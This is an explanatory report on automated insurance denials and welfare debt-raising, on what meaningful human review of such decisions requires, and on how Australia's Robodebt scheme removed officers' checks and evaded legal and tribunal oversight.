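# Automated denials and debts at scale, and the erosion of human review

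## Automated adverse decisions and what human review of them requires

Health insurers and welfare agencies make millions of payment decisions a year, and software now produces or shapes many of them. An adverse decision refuses, ends or takes back something a person has or has asked for. For example, an insurer declines to pay for a scan, a health plan stops funding a nursing home stay, or an agency tells a former benefit recipient to repay several thousand dollars. A doctor or benefits officer is often formally responsible for the decision. Human review means that a person who can change the outcome examines the individual case, before or after the decision takes effect. Review is nominal when it exists on paper but cannot change outcomes, or in practice does not.

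*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as US policymakers' default safeguard when they regulate AI in government. An earlier paper, *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019), raised the concern that such review may exist in name only. It used the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which people only rubber-stamp the output. Wagner also noted that special legal rules for fully automated decisions often stop applying once a human takes part, so an organisation can avoid them by adding a person who has very little to do.

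### What insurers and welfare agencies decide

US health plans cover treatment only if it is medically necessary, meaning that the patient clinically needs it. A plan can assess this after treatment, when it receives a claim for payment, or before treatment, by requiring an approval called prior authorization. A medical director is a physician who works for the insurer or its contractor and decides whether care is medically necessary.

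Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Medicare Advantage is its private alternative, in which the government pays an insurer a fixed amount per member to cover that member's care. Within regulatory limits, the insurer keeps whatever it does not spend on care. Freed, Biniek and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare Advantage in 2026*, count 35 million members, 55% of those eligible. UnitedHealth has 9.3 million of these members and Humana has 7 million.

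Most working-age Americans with private insurance get it through an employer. The *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026) from KFF, a health policy research organisation, estimates that employer plans cover almost 157 million people under 65. According to the policy group Center Forward (2025), some employers buy insurance from a carrier, which bears the risk, while others run a self-funded plan, paying employees' claims out of their own assets and usually hiring a third-party administrator to run the plan. That administrator is often an insurance company. Since 71% of covered workers are in self-funded plans, the company that denies a claim is frequently not the one that saves money from the denial, which makes its motive harder to infer. Employers have their own reasons to want tighter checks. In the KFF survey, 7% of firms with 200 or more workers reported that more services needed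 prior authorization than a year earlier, while 2% reported that fewer did. About half of the firms reporting an increase said that controlling cost growth was a reason.

Welfare debts arise from a different calculation. An income-tested payment shrinks as the recipient's income rises, so recipients report their earnings for each short period (a fortnight in Australia). If the agency later concludes that someone earned more than they reported, it treats the difference in benefit as an overpayment and raises a debt. But tax records usually show income for a whole year, so income averaging spreads that total evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose someone earned $13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns that person $500 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which they truthfully reported earning nothing.

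### The case for automating

At volumes like these, automation has advantages. A patient can get an approval in seconds instead of waiting days, and an agency that handles routine files by machine can put its staff on the difficult ones. Software that applies one rule to everybody also removes the inconsistency that arises when two officers read the same file differently. The European Banking Federation argued in *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2017) that human decisions are often biased and that automated ones can be fairer and more accurate. Banks have an interest in saying so, but regulators partly agree. European data protection authorities acknowledged in draft guidelines that automated decisions can improve efficiency and save resources, as the legal news site Mondaq reported. Even the royal commission into Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised incorrect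 welfare debts by computer, accepted that automation done well could improve government services, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

Reviewers can also make good decisions worse. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note that people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, sometimes override accurate or fair outputs. They also find it ironic that organisations install these systems to overcome the failings of human experts, then appoint the same experts to oversee them.

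Consistent decisions are only as good as the rule behind them, though. A mistaken rule in software affects everyone it covers, whereas an officer who misreads a rule affects only their own files. Speed is easiest to defend for approvals, where the claimant loses nothing by a quick answer. A payer can get much of the gain in speed by automating approvals and sending doubtful cases to people. Sterz and colleagues describe a technique that divides work similarly. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. If the set has one answer, the system applies it automatically; if it has several, a person picks among them. For certain tasks, people choosing from such a set make more accurate decisions. Accepting the case for automation therefore still leaves open which cases a person should examine.

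### Three designs

Software and reviewer can share the work in three ways:

- The system decides alone. Robodebt raised debts from averaged tax data largely without an officer's check.
- The system recommends and a person signs. According to lawsuits against the insurer Cigna, its doctors signed denials in batches after a program called PxDx had picked out the claims.
- The system forecasts, and the forecast shapes which cases a person sees and when. nH Predict, a tool that naviHealth used for UnitedHealth and Humana plans, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, ahead of any doctor's decision to stop paying.

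The influence of a forecast is the hardest to see from outside, because a person may still make a real decision at the end. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), met this problem when it examined recruitment software. Employers told the regulator that a human made the decision, because managers looked at candidates' scores and chose whom to take forward. In one case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager reads the answers of candidates marked green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO classed the red rejections as solely automated, even though the same manager genuinely reviewed the green candidates. Wagner found a similar filter at Facebook, where the number of user complaints helped determine whether a moderator saw a post.

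None of this depends on advanced technology. The software may follow fixed rules that someone wrote down, which give the same result for the same inputs, or it may use a statistical model, which finds patterns in past cases and produces an estimate for a new one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers both in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Robodebt used fixed rules, which the royal commission described as rigid and in place until somebody changed them. As an example of a statistical model, the EDPS cites a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation and frequently followed the score. Review can become nominal with either kind of software, but a reviewer with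 access to a written rule can look for the faulty step, whereas a reviewer of a model may see only a score.

### Three places for a check

The EDPS regards human review of a case before the decision takes effect as potentially the most consequential kind of oversight, since the reviewer can still stop a wrong output before it harms anyone. The basic measure of this review is the override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers change before the decision goes out.

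A person can also examine the case on appeal. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. Appeals cost far less to staff because reviewers open only the files of people who object. The ICO similarly distinguishes routine oversight of decisions from case-by-case intervention after an automated decision. But appeals don't help people who never file one, and when a reversal comes late, it is easier to refund money than to make up for missed weeks of therapy.

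The remaining place for human review is over the system as a whole. A reviewer with one file may see an odd result but have no way of knowing that ten thousand other files contain the same error, which an auditor could discover from a sample of the logs. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests how this could work. An organisation would record and analyse every override and audit a fixed share of decisions (for example, 10%), including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. It would also insert artificial anomalies to test whether operators notice them, and let operators halt the entire system if they suspected a general fault. The Robodebt royal commission recommended that an outside public body have the power to monitor and audit automated decisions across government.

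System-level checks cannot replace the examination of individual cases. The specialists who helped design and configure the scoring in some employers' tools had finished long before any candidate applied, and the ICO did not accept their work as human involvement in the resulting decisions.

### Five conditions for effective review

Sterz and colleagues start from the view that the purpose of human oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that oversight is effective if and only if the reviewer meets four conditions, each to a degree that suits the setting. The reviewer must have some action available that would avert the harm (causal power), know enough to recognise the danger and the remedy (epistemic access), be able to choose that action and carry it through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). The EDPS adopted these conditions with some rewording and added advice to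 employers, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extended them to the design of jobs and screens. Wagner had earlier drawn up seven criteria for identifying quasi-automation, using self-driving cars, border searches and content moderation as cases.

Much of what human review requires concerns the reviewer's state of mind, which outsiders can rarely observe. Stated as working conditions that a court or an auditor could examine, the five requirements are authority to change the outcome, the case information, enough time, freedom from penalty for disagreeing, and a visible effect on outcomes.

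Reviewers must be able to use the authority they are given. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or objections that the workplace ignores by default. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, England's exam regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. Ofqual set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

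Reviewers need information about the facts of the case as well as the system's output. A reviewer who sees only the data that went into the software can check whether it processed that data properly, but not whether something important was missing. The Dutch data protection authority therefore expects reviewers to weigh all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Wagner's criterion of qualification also applies, since a full medical file is of little use to a reviewer who cannot interpret it.

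Wagner cites an estimate from the EU's border agency that a guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Whether a given time per case is too short depends on what the reviewer has to determine, so no single minimum would suit every task. The EDPS notes, for example, that confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. Its checklist includes a maximum workload per shift and freedom from other duties during review.

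Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the system safely. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues point out that even requiring a written report for an override may lead reviewers to let the output stand if they doubt they could justify changing it. Wagner warns that the more legal liability an organisation places on the reviewer, the more likely it is that the reviewer is there to take the blame when the system fails.

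The fifth requirement, a visible effect on outcomes, is the easiest to measure and also to misread. Wagner argues that reviewers should regularly use their authority to change decisions, and that a reviewer who almost always agrees with the machine probably lacks real agency. But reviewers would also rarely override a very accurate system. A high override rate is not reassuring either, because in the EDPS's view a system that needs frequent correction should not be in use at all. To interpret an override rate, one has to know roughly how many recommendations were wrong, which requires independently reviewing a sample of cases or planting errors.

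Researchers disagree about whether people can oversee algorithms effectively even under good conditions. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 40 such policies and concludes that they assume people can oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people cannot do. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues consider the research mixed and cite operators who did catch a system's errors. They also report that critics propose requiring evidence that people can oversee a particular system before anyone relies on them to do it.

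## Robodebt: how officers' checks were removed from welfare debts

Before 2015, an officer of Australia's Department of Human Services investigated a suspected overpayment before the department raised a debt. Robodebt took most of that work away from officers and gave much of it to the people suspected of having been overpaid. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, an account of later inquiries into officials' conduct. Human Services paid benefits and recovered overpayments, mostly under the name Centrelink, while the separate Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and legislation.

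### The royal commission's evidence

The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. An Australian royal commission is not a court and cannot convict anyone or order compensation, but it can compel people to hand over documents and testify under oath. Journalists, by contrast, mostly depend on what people choose to tell them, and the complaint that opens a lawsuit gives only one side's version of events. The government had to produce more than 958,000 documents for the commission, which heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. These totals appear in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the preface and overview of the commission's final report.

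These powers mattered because officials' testimony often left gaps. The commission filled them with emails, briefs and other documents from the time, and quoted many at length. It also acknowledged some limits. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records, for example, that the commission did not assume the frontline staff who gave evidence were typical of their colleagues.

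The royal commission's conclusions about individuals are less settled than its account of how the debts arose. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) follows that account. It examined six people whom the royal commission had referred and found that two had engaged in corrupt conduct and four had not.

### How officers checked overpayments before 2015

Australian employers report to the tax office what they have paid each worker. The old process started from those reports:

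1. The department compared the employer's figure with the earnings that the recipient had declared.
2. It selected the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment, about 20,000 a year.
3. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a ready explanation.
4. If there was none, the officer required the employer to provide more specific payment information, using powers under social security law.
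5. The officer determined whether the person had received too much. If so, the department could raise a debt and recover it.

A discrepancy was therefore only a reason to investigate. The fourth step mattered because the Social Security Act 1991 bases benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, which a yearly total does not show. The law allowed officers to use averages in limited circumstances. According to the Attorney-General's Department, they did so rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other information suggesting that the average was reliable. For example, an average could be suitable for someone who confirmed earning a regular wage all year.

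### What Robodebt changed at each step

The department kept the data match but stopped limiting reviews to the most promising files. The initial plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 43 times the number of files that officers had been reviewing each year. Later budget updates added five more years. Officials seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant hundreds of thousands of debts. The commission pointed out that officers had already reviewed about 20,000 files for each of the original three years and had probably found most of the overpaid money.

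The department replaced the officer's first enquiry with a letter telling the recipient to go online. It deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letter and instructed officers to direct people to the website. It sent the letters to whatever postal address or online government account it had on record, though a former recipient might have moved house or stopped checking the account years earlier.

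Recipients also had to find out what had happened, which had been the officer's job. To dispute the tax data, they needed evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their former employers had closed or would not help. Some recipients had left a job on bad terms, or did not want a former employer to know they had been on benefits.

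The software then calculated the debt. It averaged the employer's figure if the recipient did not respond, could not explain the discrepancy, or agreed with the figure. Someone trying to cooperate could log on and confirm the correct total for the year, without any warning that the system would spread that total evenly over the year and raise a debt from the result.

The department added a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee, to debts. This assumed that the person had failed to report income, but nobody had established that. The debt notice did not explain the calculation, so a recipient who suspected a mistake had little to check.

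Debt recovery was also partly automatic. People still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department began withholding money from their payments. The department could also issue a garnishee notice, which orders a third party such as a bank or the tax office to hand over a debtor's money. Computers generated the vast majority of these notices, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

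Officials defended the design by saying that recipients could correct the data and that averaging was a "last resort" for when they did not. This argument is reasonable if nearly everybody receives the letter, understands it and has the records, but the department had evidence to the contrary from pilots it ran in May and June 2015. About 60% of the 2,600 recipients in the pilots did not respond, a much higher proportion than the budget had assumed. The commission concluded that, at full scale, about 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Under the old process, when a recipient could not explain a discrepancy, the department could ask the employer.

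The department kept a staff-assisted review for some people whose files carried a "vulnerability indicator", a flag for circumstances such as illness that might call for extra support. It decided that the indicators for released prisoners and for people with significant caring responsibilities were not relevant to these reviews, and for at least part of the scheme it also disregarded past indicators. So whether someone got help from an officer depended on a flag that might be missing or out of date.

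### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a person earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and then the job ends. For the other 13 fortnights of the year, the person earns nothing, reports this truthfully and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule invented for this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. The person had no income while on the benefit, so they were entitled to the full A$500 and owe nothing.

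Averaging divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. The calculation then runs as follows:

- Benefit reduction per fortnight: 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450
- False debt over 13 fortnights: 13 × A$450 = A$5,850

A 10% penalty would raise the demand to A$6,435. Averaging also understates the person's income in the 13 fortnights they worked, but this does not reduce the debt, because they claimed no benefit then.

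The error depends on how precisely the employer reported the period of work. The system often averaged income over the dates the employer gave. If those dates covered only the 13 working fortnights, it would assign A$2,000 to each of them and nothing to the rest, and there would be no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Even with exact dates, averaging would misstate the income of someone whose hours varied between fortnights.

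Part-time and casual work is common among people on benefits, partly because governments have encouraged it. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that Australia has amended its social security legislation more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take such jobs.

Averaging can also produce a debt that is too small. If the person in the example had secretly drawn the A$500 benefit during the 13 working fortnights instead, the true overpayment would be A$6,500, but averaging would still give A$5,850. In 2014, before the scheme began, the department tested the method by comparing averaged debts with manual calculations. Just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the manual amount. The method therefore rarely gave the right answer, though the differences could be in either direction.

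### Which checks came back, and what they changed

The scheme had four main versions. "PAYG" in the first version's name stands for "pay as you go", the system under which Australian employers withhold tax from wages.

| Version | Start | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| PAYG Manual Compliance Intervention | July 2015 | Officers handled reviews but could rely on tax data when recipients did not respond |
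| Online Compliance Intervention | July 2016 | Recipients answered online and software calculated most debts |
| Employment Income Confirmation | February 2017 | Staff carried out a manual step before averaging |
| Check and Update Past Income | October 2018 | Recipients used a redesigned website |

Officers still did the work in the first version of Robodebt, but the department had already changed the rule they followed so that unconfirmed tax data could support a debt. Its use of averaging rose dramatically. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, was concerned that the process could not identify all the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes her 2017 email to the head of the department, which described "a very dramatic change" in how it assessed income and calculated debts.

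The online version removed officers from most cases. After a limited release, the department expanded it in September 2016 to 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files officers had previously reviewed in a year. The software sometimes deleted income details that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those subject to the online system.

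Officers who noticed errors may not have been free to fix them. According to the extracts from Self Employed Australia, a whistle-blower alleged that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence the person or employer had already provided. The department publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect, but it also introduced a manual check, which the commission regarded as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

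By then, newspapers and social media were full of accounts of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom first heard of the debt from a debt collector. The department paused the online system in January 2017 while it made improvements, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. From February to August, it also suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. The minister, Alan Tudge, had the department add a manual step before any calculation that used averaging.

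The department also had to abandon the idea that almost every review would take place online, and it hired more staff on short-term contracts to handle enquiries. In 2018 it began using labour hire workers because the government did not want to employ more public servants for the job. Some staff said they had not received adequate training.

These changes probably helped people who could produce evidence. Under Employment Income Confirmation, about 48% of people who received a first letter did not end up with a debt. The department had reported that, for letters sent in the second half of 2016, about 80% of reviews led to a debt once finalised, which would leave about 20% without one. The two figures may count unfinished reviews differently, so they are only a rough guide to the improvement.

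The calculation stayed the same for people without evidence. Staff carried out the new manual step first, but the department still used averaging, and recipients still had to disprove the debt. Between the 2017–18 and 2019–20 financial years, the department used averaging in 52% to 66% of debts.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, reported more favourable results in *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising* in April 2019. The report said that the department had redesigned its online and manual processes, and that the share of debts it reduced or cancelled after the person made contact had fallen from about 16% to about 8%. This share is a poor measure of accuracy because it misses errors in the debts of people who never made contact, and those who did could still fail to find old payslips. The government later cancelled all debts that relied wholly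 or partly on averaging, including any that had been upheld after the person made contact.

The department kept raising debts solely from averaged tax data until November 2019, almost three years after the heavy public criticism of late 2016. The minister then responsible announced the end of this practice after two court challenges and advice from the government's own lawyers. The scheme closed in June 2020.

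### The finding on the human element

The commission concluded that Robodebt's early automation did much of the damage by "removing the human element" (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). It also blamed careless design and the suppression of concerns.

The finding best fits the online system of 2016. An officer following the old process would have phoned the recipient or written to the employer, and would often have learned that the person had not worked in the fortnights in question. Averaging income without these enquiries could not reveal this, even if the software calculated the average correctly.

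Officers ran the reviews in 2015 and staff performed the manual step from 2017, but income averaging continued in both periods. An officer with only a yearly total could confirm that it matched the tax record, but not that the person had earned anything in a particular fortnight. The safeguard before 2015 was therefore that officers had to look for the missing facts before deciding whether there was a debt, and had the power to obtain them. Restoring that search for every discrepancy would have meant far more work for the department, or far fewer reviews.

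### The harm

Counts of the people affected vary. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice* (2022), estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The royal commission's figures are similar, with A$746 million refunded to some 381,000 people and A$1.751 billion in debts written off. The Senate committee's wording suggests that the money people repaid was part of the debt originally raised, so adding the refunds to the total would probably count the same money twice. The government used a broader count of more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

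Some of these people had been overpaid, and the commission accepted that reporting irregular earnings by the fortnight made mistakes hard to avoid. The debts were unlawful because averaging alone could not prove them. Nobody knows how many of the recovered debts, if calculated from payslips, would have been smaller than the cost of recovering them. Overall, the scheme cost the government an estimated net A$565 million.

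Refunds could not undo all the harm. People described the strain of having to prove their innocence, and some paid money they did not owe because they lacked the records or the strength to dispute the debt. Many said the accusation left them feeling vilified, with effects that lasted for years. The scheme also harmed employees, some of whom took calls from people in acute distress. One reported a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder.

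The mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme gave evidence to the commission. The commission knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from a discrepancy letter sent in 2017, and it was confident there were others. The department had known since September 2015 that one of the two men had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. The commission found that his file should have carried a vulnerability indicator. Services Australia, the department's successor, could not say how many people had died by suicide because of the scheme, and the commission acknowledged that a reliable figure would be hard to gather.

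## Robodebt: why warnings and outside oversight did not stop it

Government lawyers warned against Robodebt before it began, staff objected once it was running, and tribunal members rejected hundreds of its debts. The scheme still lasted until a court case in 2019. Much of what went wrong happened in the exchanges between Human Services, which ran it, and Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation.

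### The legal advice of 2014

The idea came from Human Services' compliance branch, which was under increasing pressure to review more cases. In June 2014 the branch proposed averaging income more widely than the department's own policy allowed. In its memo, it wrote that "legislation itself is not a barrier" and cited a section of the Social Security Act that permits a form of averaging only in specific circumstances. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the royal commission called this a complete misunderstanding of the section. The commission found no evidence that the two officials behind the plan, neither a lawyer, knew at the time that it was unlawful.

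Officials from the two departments discussed the plan in October 2014 at informal meetings without agendas or minutes. Social Services officials disliked the plan and consulted the department's lawyers, who advised that a debt based on "smoothing" a year's income might not be consistent with the legislation. The wording was cautious, but senior officials understood the advice. In January 2015 a colleague strongly advised Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, against the plan. She later agreed that the legal advice he described was unequivocal.

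Human Services kept developing the proposal while Social Services was still getting legal advice. The lawyers had no power to halt the work, so their warning mattered only if officials passed it on to the ministers who would decide.

### The proposal that went to Cabinet

Early in 2015 Human Services drafted a brief for Scott Morrison, the new Minister for Social Services. Social Services sent back objections, which Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, forwarded to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". The next draft Social Services received no longer mentioned averaging or the need for new legislation. The version Morrison signed on 20 February did indicate that the law would have to change, but a reader could not easily tell that averaging was the reason.

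The plan then went to the Expenditure Review Committee, the Cabinet committee that approves budget measures, as one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio. By this stage the document did not explicitly mention averaging, and it included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved the measure on 25 March 2015.

The royal commission concluded that Withnell set out to mislead Cabinet. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the document was misleading and stayed silent. Campbell accepted that it was apt to mislead but described her failure to correct it as an oversight. The commission found that Morrison let Cabinet be misled by not asking why the legal position had changed between the two documents.

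The National Anti-Corruption Commission later questioned more than 40 witnesses and came to different conclusions about several of these people. In its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), the deputy commissioner in charge found that Withnell had misled two Social Services officials by telling them that the online system would not involve averaging. But she was not satisfied that he meant to mislead Cabinet, because colleagues might have persuaded him by late February that no new legislation was needed. She found that neither Campbell nor Morrison had engaged in corrupt conduct.

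Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed this outcome. He quoted the deputy commissioner's reasoning that ministers were expected to rely on their departments' advice, that he had done so, and that the departments had failed to tell him legislation was required. He also cited her evidence of a longstanding practice of averaging as a last resort to argue that he had told the royal commission the truth. The royal commission had rejected that part of his testimony as untrue. Both inquiries accepted that the Cabinet document was misleading, but they disagreed about who knew this and who should have noticed.

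### Savings and ministerial pressure

The royal commission attributed much of the officials' behaviour to what it called a powerful drive for savings. Governments regarded the welfare budget as a dependable source of savings. By 22 January 2015 Morrison had told the public and the leaders of both departments that he intended to make savings there, and the compliance branch's plan was what he was looking for. Some staff in Human Services doubted that the plan was ready, but they kept quiet or were not heard because of a perceived need to "just get it done". Poor relations between the departments added to the problem, because Human Services was reluctant to share information with the other department, which had the legal expertise.

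The same pressure affected news from the pilots, in which about 60% of recipients had not responded. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Campbell, but an email in November 2015 recorded Withnell's advice that it would not go to her. The commission thought she had either heard the results in person and preferred not to have them in writing, or never received them because her staff feared delivering bad news. It considered that either possibility reflected poorly on her management.

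Stopping the scheme became harder as the government came to depend on the projected savings. The government expanded the scheme in its 2016 election commitments, and the expected revenue was a significant part of its plan to balance the budget. In 2017 it hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the scheme's clumsier parts, but never took delivery of the critical report the firm prepared.

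All of this could happen without a minister ordering anything unlawful. The commission inferred the influence of savings targets from the timing of emails and officials' own descriptions of the pressure. This is good evidence that officials worked under pressure, but weaker evidence of why any one of them acted as they did.

### Staff and public critics

Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who emailed Campbell about the change in how the department calculated debts, had taken her concerns to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, then to her director. She wrote to Campbell on 25 January 2017, the same day Campbell assured all staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. The royal commission found that this assurance was false and that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. Taylor had identified a fault in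 the method itself, but everyone she approached worked for the organisation that had promised the savings.

Outside criticism led to some fixes but did not change the method. The head of the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister, Alan Tudge, about averaging and about making recipients disprove their debts. Tudge dealt with some of the practical problems she raised, but not with these two. He also used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage complaints, which the commission called an abuse of power. The commission accepted that he believed Cabinet's decision bound him and that he partly wanted to make the system easier to use. He could still have investigated the averaging and taken the problem to a more senior minister.

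By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families partly blamed the scheme. Human Services investigated one of these cases at his request, but only superficially, checking whether staff had followed procedure. Neither department then asked whether the scheme was producing false debts in general.

### The Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation in January 2017, at the height of the public criticism. Human Services had no legal advice on averaging as Robodebt used it, although its acting secretary had asked for some on 6 January. The royal commission found that Campbell told officials to stop working on the request because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might discover the scheme was unlawful. The department's lawyers had produced only arguments that the royal commission called weak and unconvincing, and their head, Annette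 Musolino, did not put the risk in writing or recommend outside advice. The anti-corruption commission found that neither Campbell nor Musolino had engaged in corrupt conduct.

Social Services had unfavourable legal advice from 2014. In early 2017 it obtained a second opinion that supported the scheme, but the royal commission judged that opinion to be wrong and found that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. The department still had to explain the 2014 advice. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Wilson left that advice out of the department's first response to the Ombudsman. When the office asked again, the commission found, she knowingly misled it by saying that Human Services had since revised its plan, so the lawyers in 2014 had been considering a different proposal.

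The Ombudsman therefore eventually saw the advice, but it came with a false account of its subject and without the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the account was false. In April 2017 he concluded that the online system was operating consistently with the law. Human Services resumed the scheme, now with a favourable report from an independent body.

Wilson told the anti-corruption commission that she had believed the online system did not involve averaging. The royal commission had not accepted that she was unaware of the averaging before January 2017, because it found that she attended a meeting in March 2016 at which a Human Services official showed slides disclosing it. Deception only partly explains the Ombudsman's failure, because the office had a legal opinion that contradicted the departments' position and accepted their reason for disregarding it. The royal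 commission counted the office among the ineffective checks.

### Why hundreds of tribunal rulings changed nothing

Someone who disputed a welfare debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that re-examined the facts and could replace the department's decision with its own. This was genuine human review because the member hearing the case had the authority, evidence and time to reach a different answer. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains how the tribunal's rulings nevertheless had no effect on the scheme. Kyrou, a judge, was the tribunal's president when he gave this account.

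The tribunal heard welfare cases at two levels. First-level hearings were private, the recipient was the only party present, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. Either side could then ask for a second review, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decision, so only a second-level case was likely to make the problem public.

Suppose a tribunal member decides that averaging cannot prove a debt and sets aside a demand for A$4,000. The department cancels that debt. Later, another recipient brings the same problem to a different member. The recipient has never heard of the first ruling, the member may not have either, and the department does not mention it. The second recipient has to win the same argument, and a third who never appeals pays the debt.

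Between 2016 and 2022, first-level members questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions. They accepted it as appropriate in the circumstances in about 114 others. Roughly four in five of these rulings went against the department's method. Yet Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the number of false debts at 794,000, or more than 1,800 for every adverse ruling.

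Terry Carney, a law professor, made one of those rulings as a member of the tribunal. In March 2017 he directed the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to attend the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions ignored two of the questions and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. The department's lawyers saw no grounds for challenging the ruling. The department did not change its practice, and in later cases it did not tell the tribunal about the ruling, although its duties as a litigant required it to.

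The department treated every other adverse first-level ruling the same way and never asked for a second-level review. In May 2018, a recommendation against challenging one of them openly argued that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and risk undermining the whole approach. Losing a published case could have cost the department all the other debts it was claiming, whereas giving up one debt cost it a few thousand dollars.

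The department argued in its defence that tribunal members did not all agree. This had some merit, because first-level rulings did not bind other members and more than a hundred had gone the other way. But if the department believed the law was unsettled, it could have asked the second level to settle it. Some of its staff seem to have seen that not appealing implied agreement. The New Daily (2023) reported an email in which a colleague of Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, warned that not appealing a "zero-debt" decision would "open up Pandora's box". It also reported that Bundy told the royal commission she had never read a key 2017 ruling. The head of the department was not informed of the tribunal's decisions, despite having a legal duty to take account of them.

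The Administrative Review Council, which monitored how federal agencies made decisions and how the tribunal reviewed them, might have noticed the pattern. But the government stopped funding it in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt. That left the department best placed to see all the rulings together, and it had strong reasons not to publicise them.

### The court cases and the settlements

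Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The court sits in public, and a department cannot treat the court's rulings on the law as applying to only one person. Officials recognised this in a June 2019 brief on the Masterton case to Stuart Robert, by then the responsible minister. They advised that if the government lost on lawfulness, it would have to consider new legislation or different administrative arrangements, according to royal commission text reposted by the blog North Coast Voices.

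In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averages alone, and on 27 November the court made its orders in Amato's case. Carney notes that the orders treated the debt decision as legally irrational because there was no evidence capable of proving the debt. Social Services' lawyers had identified essentially the same problem five years earlier.

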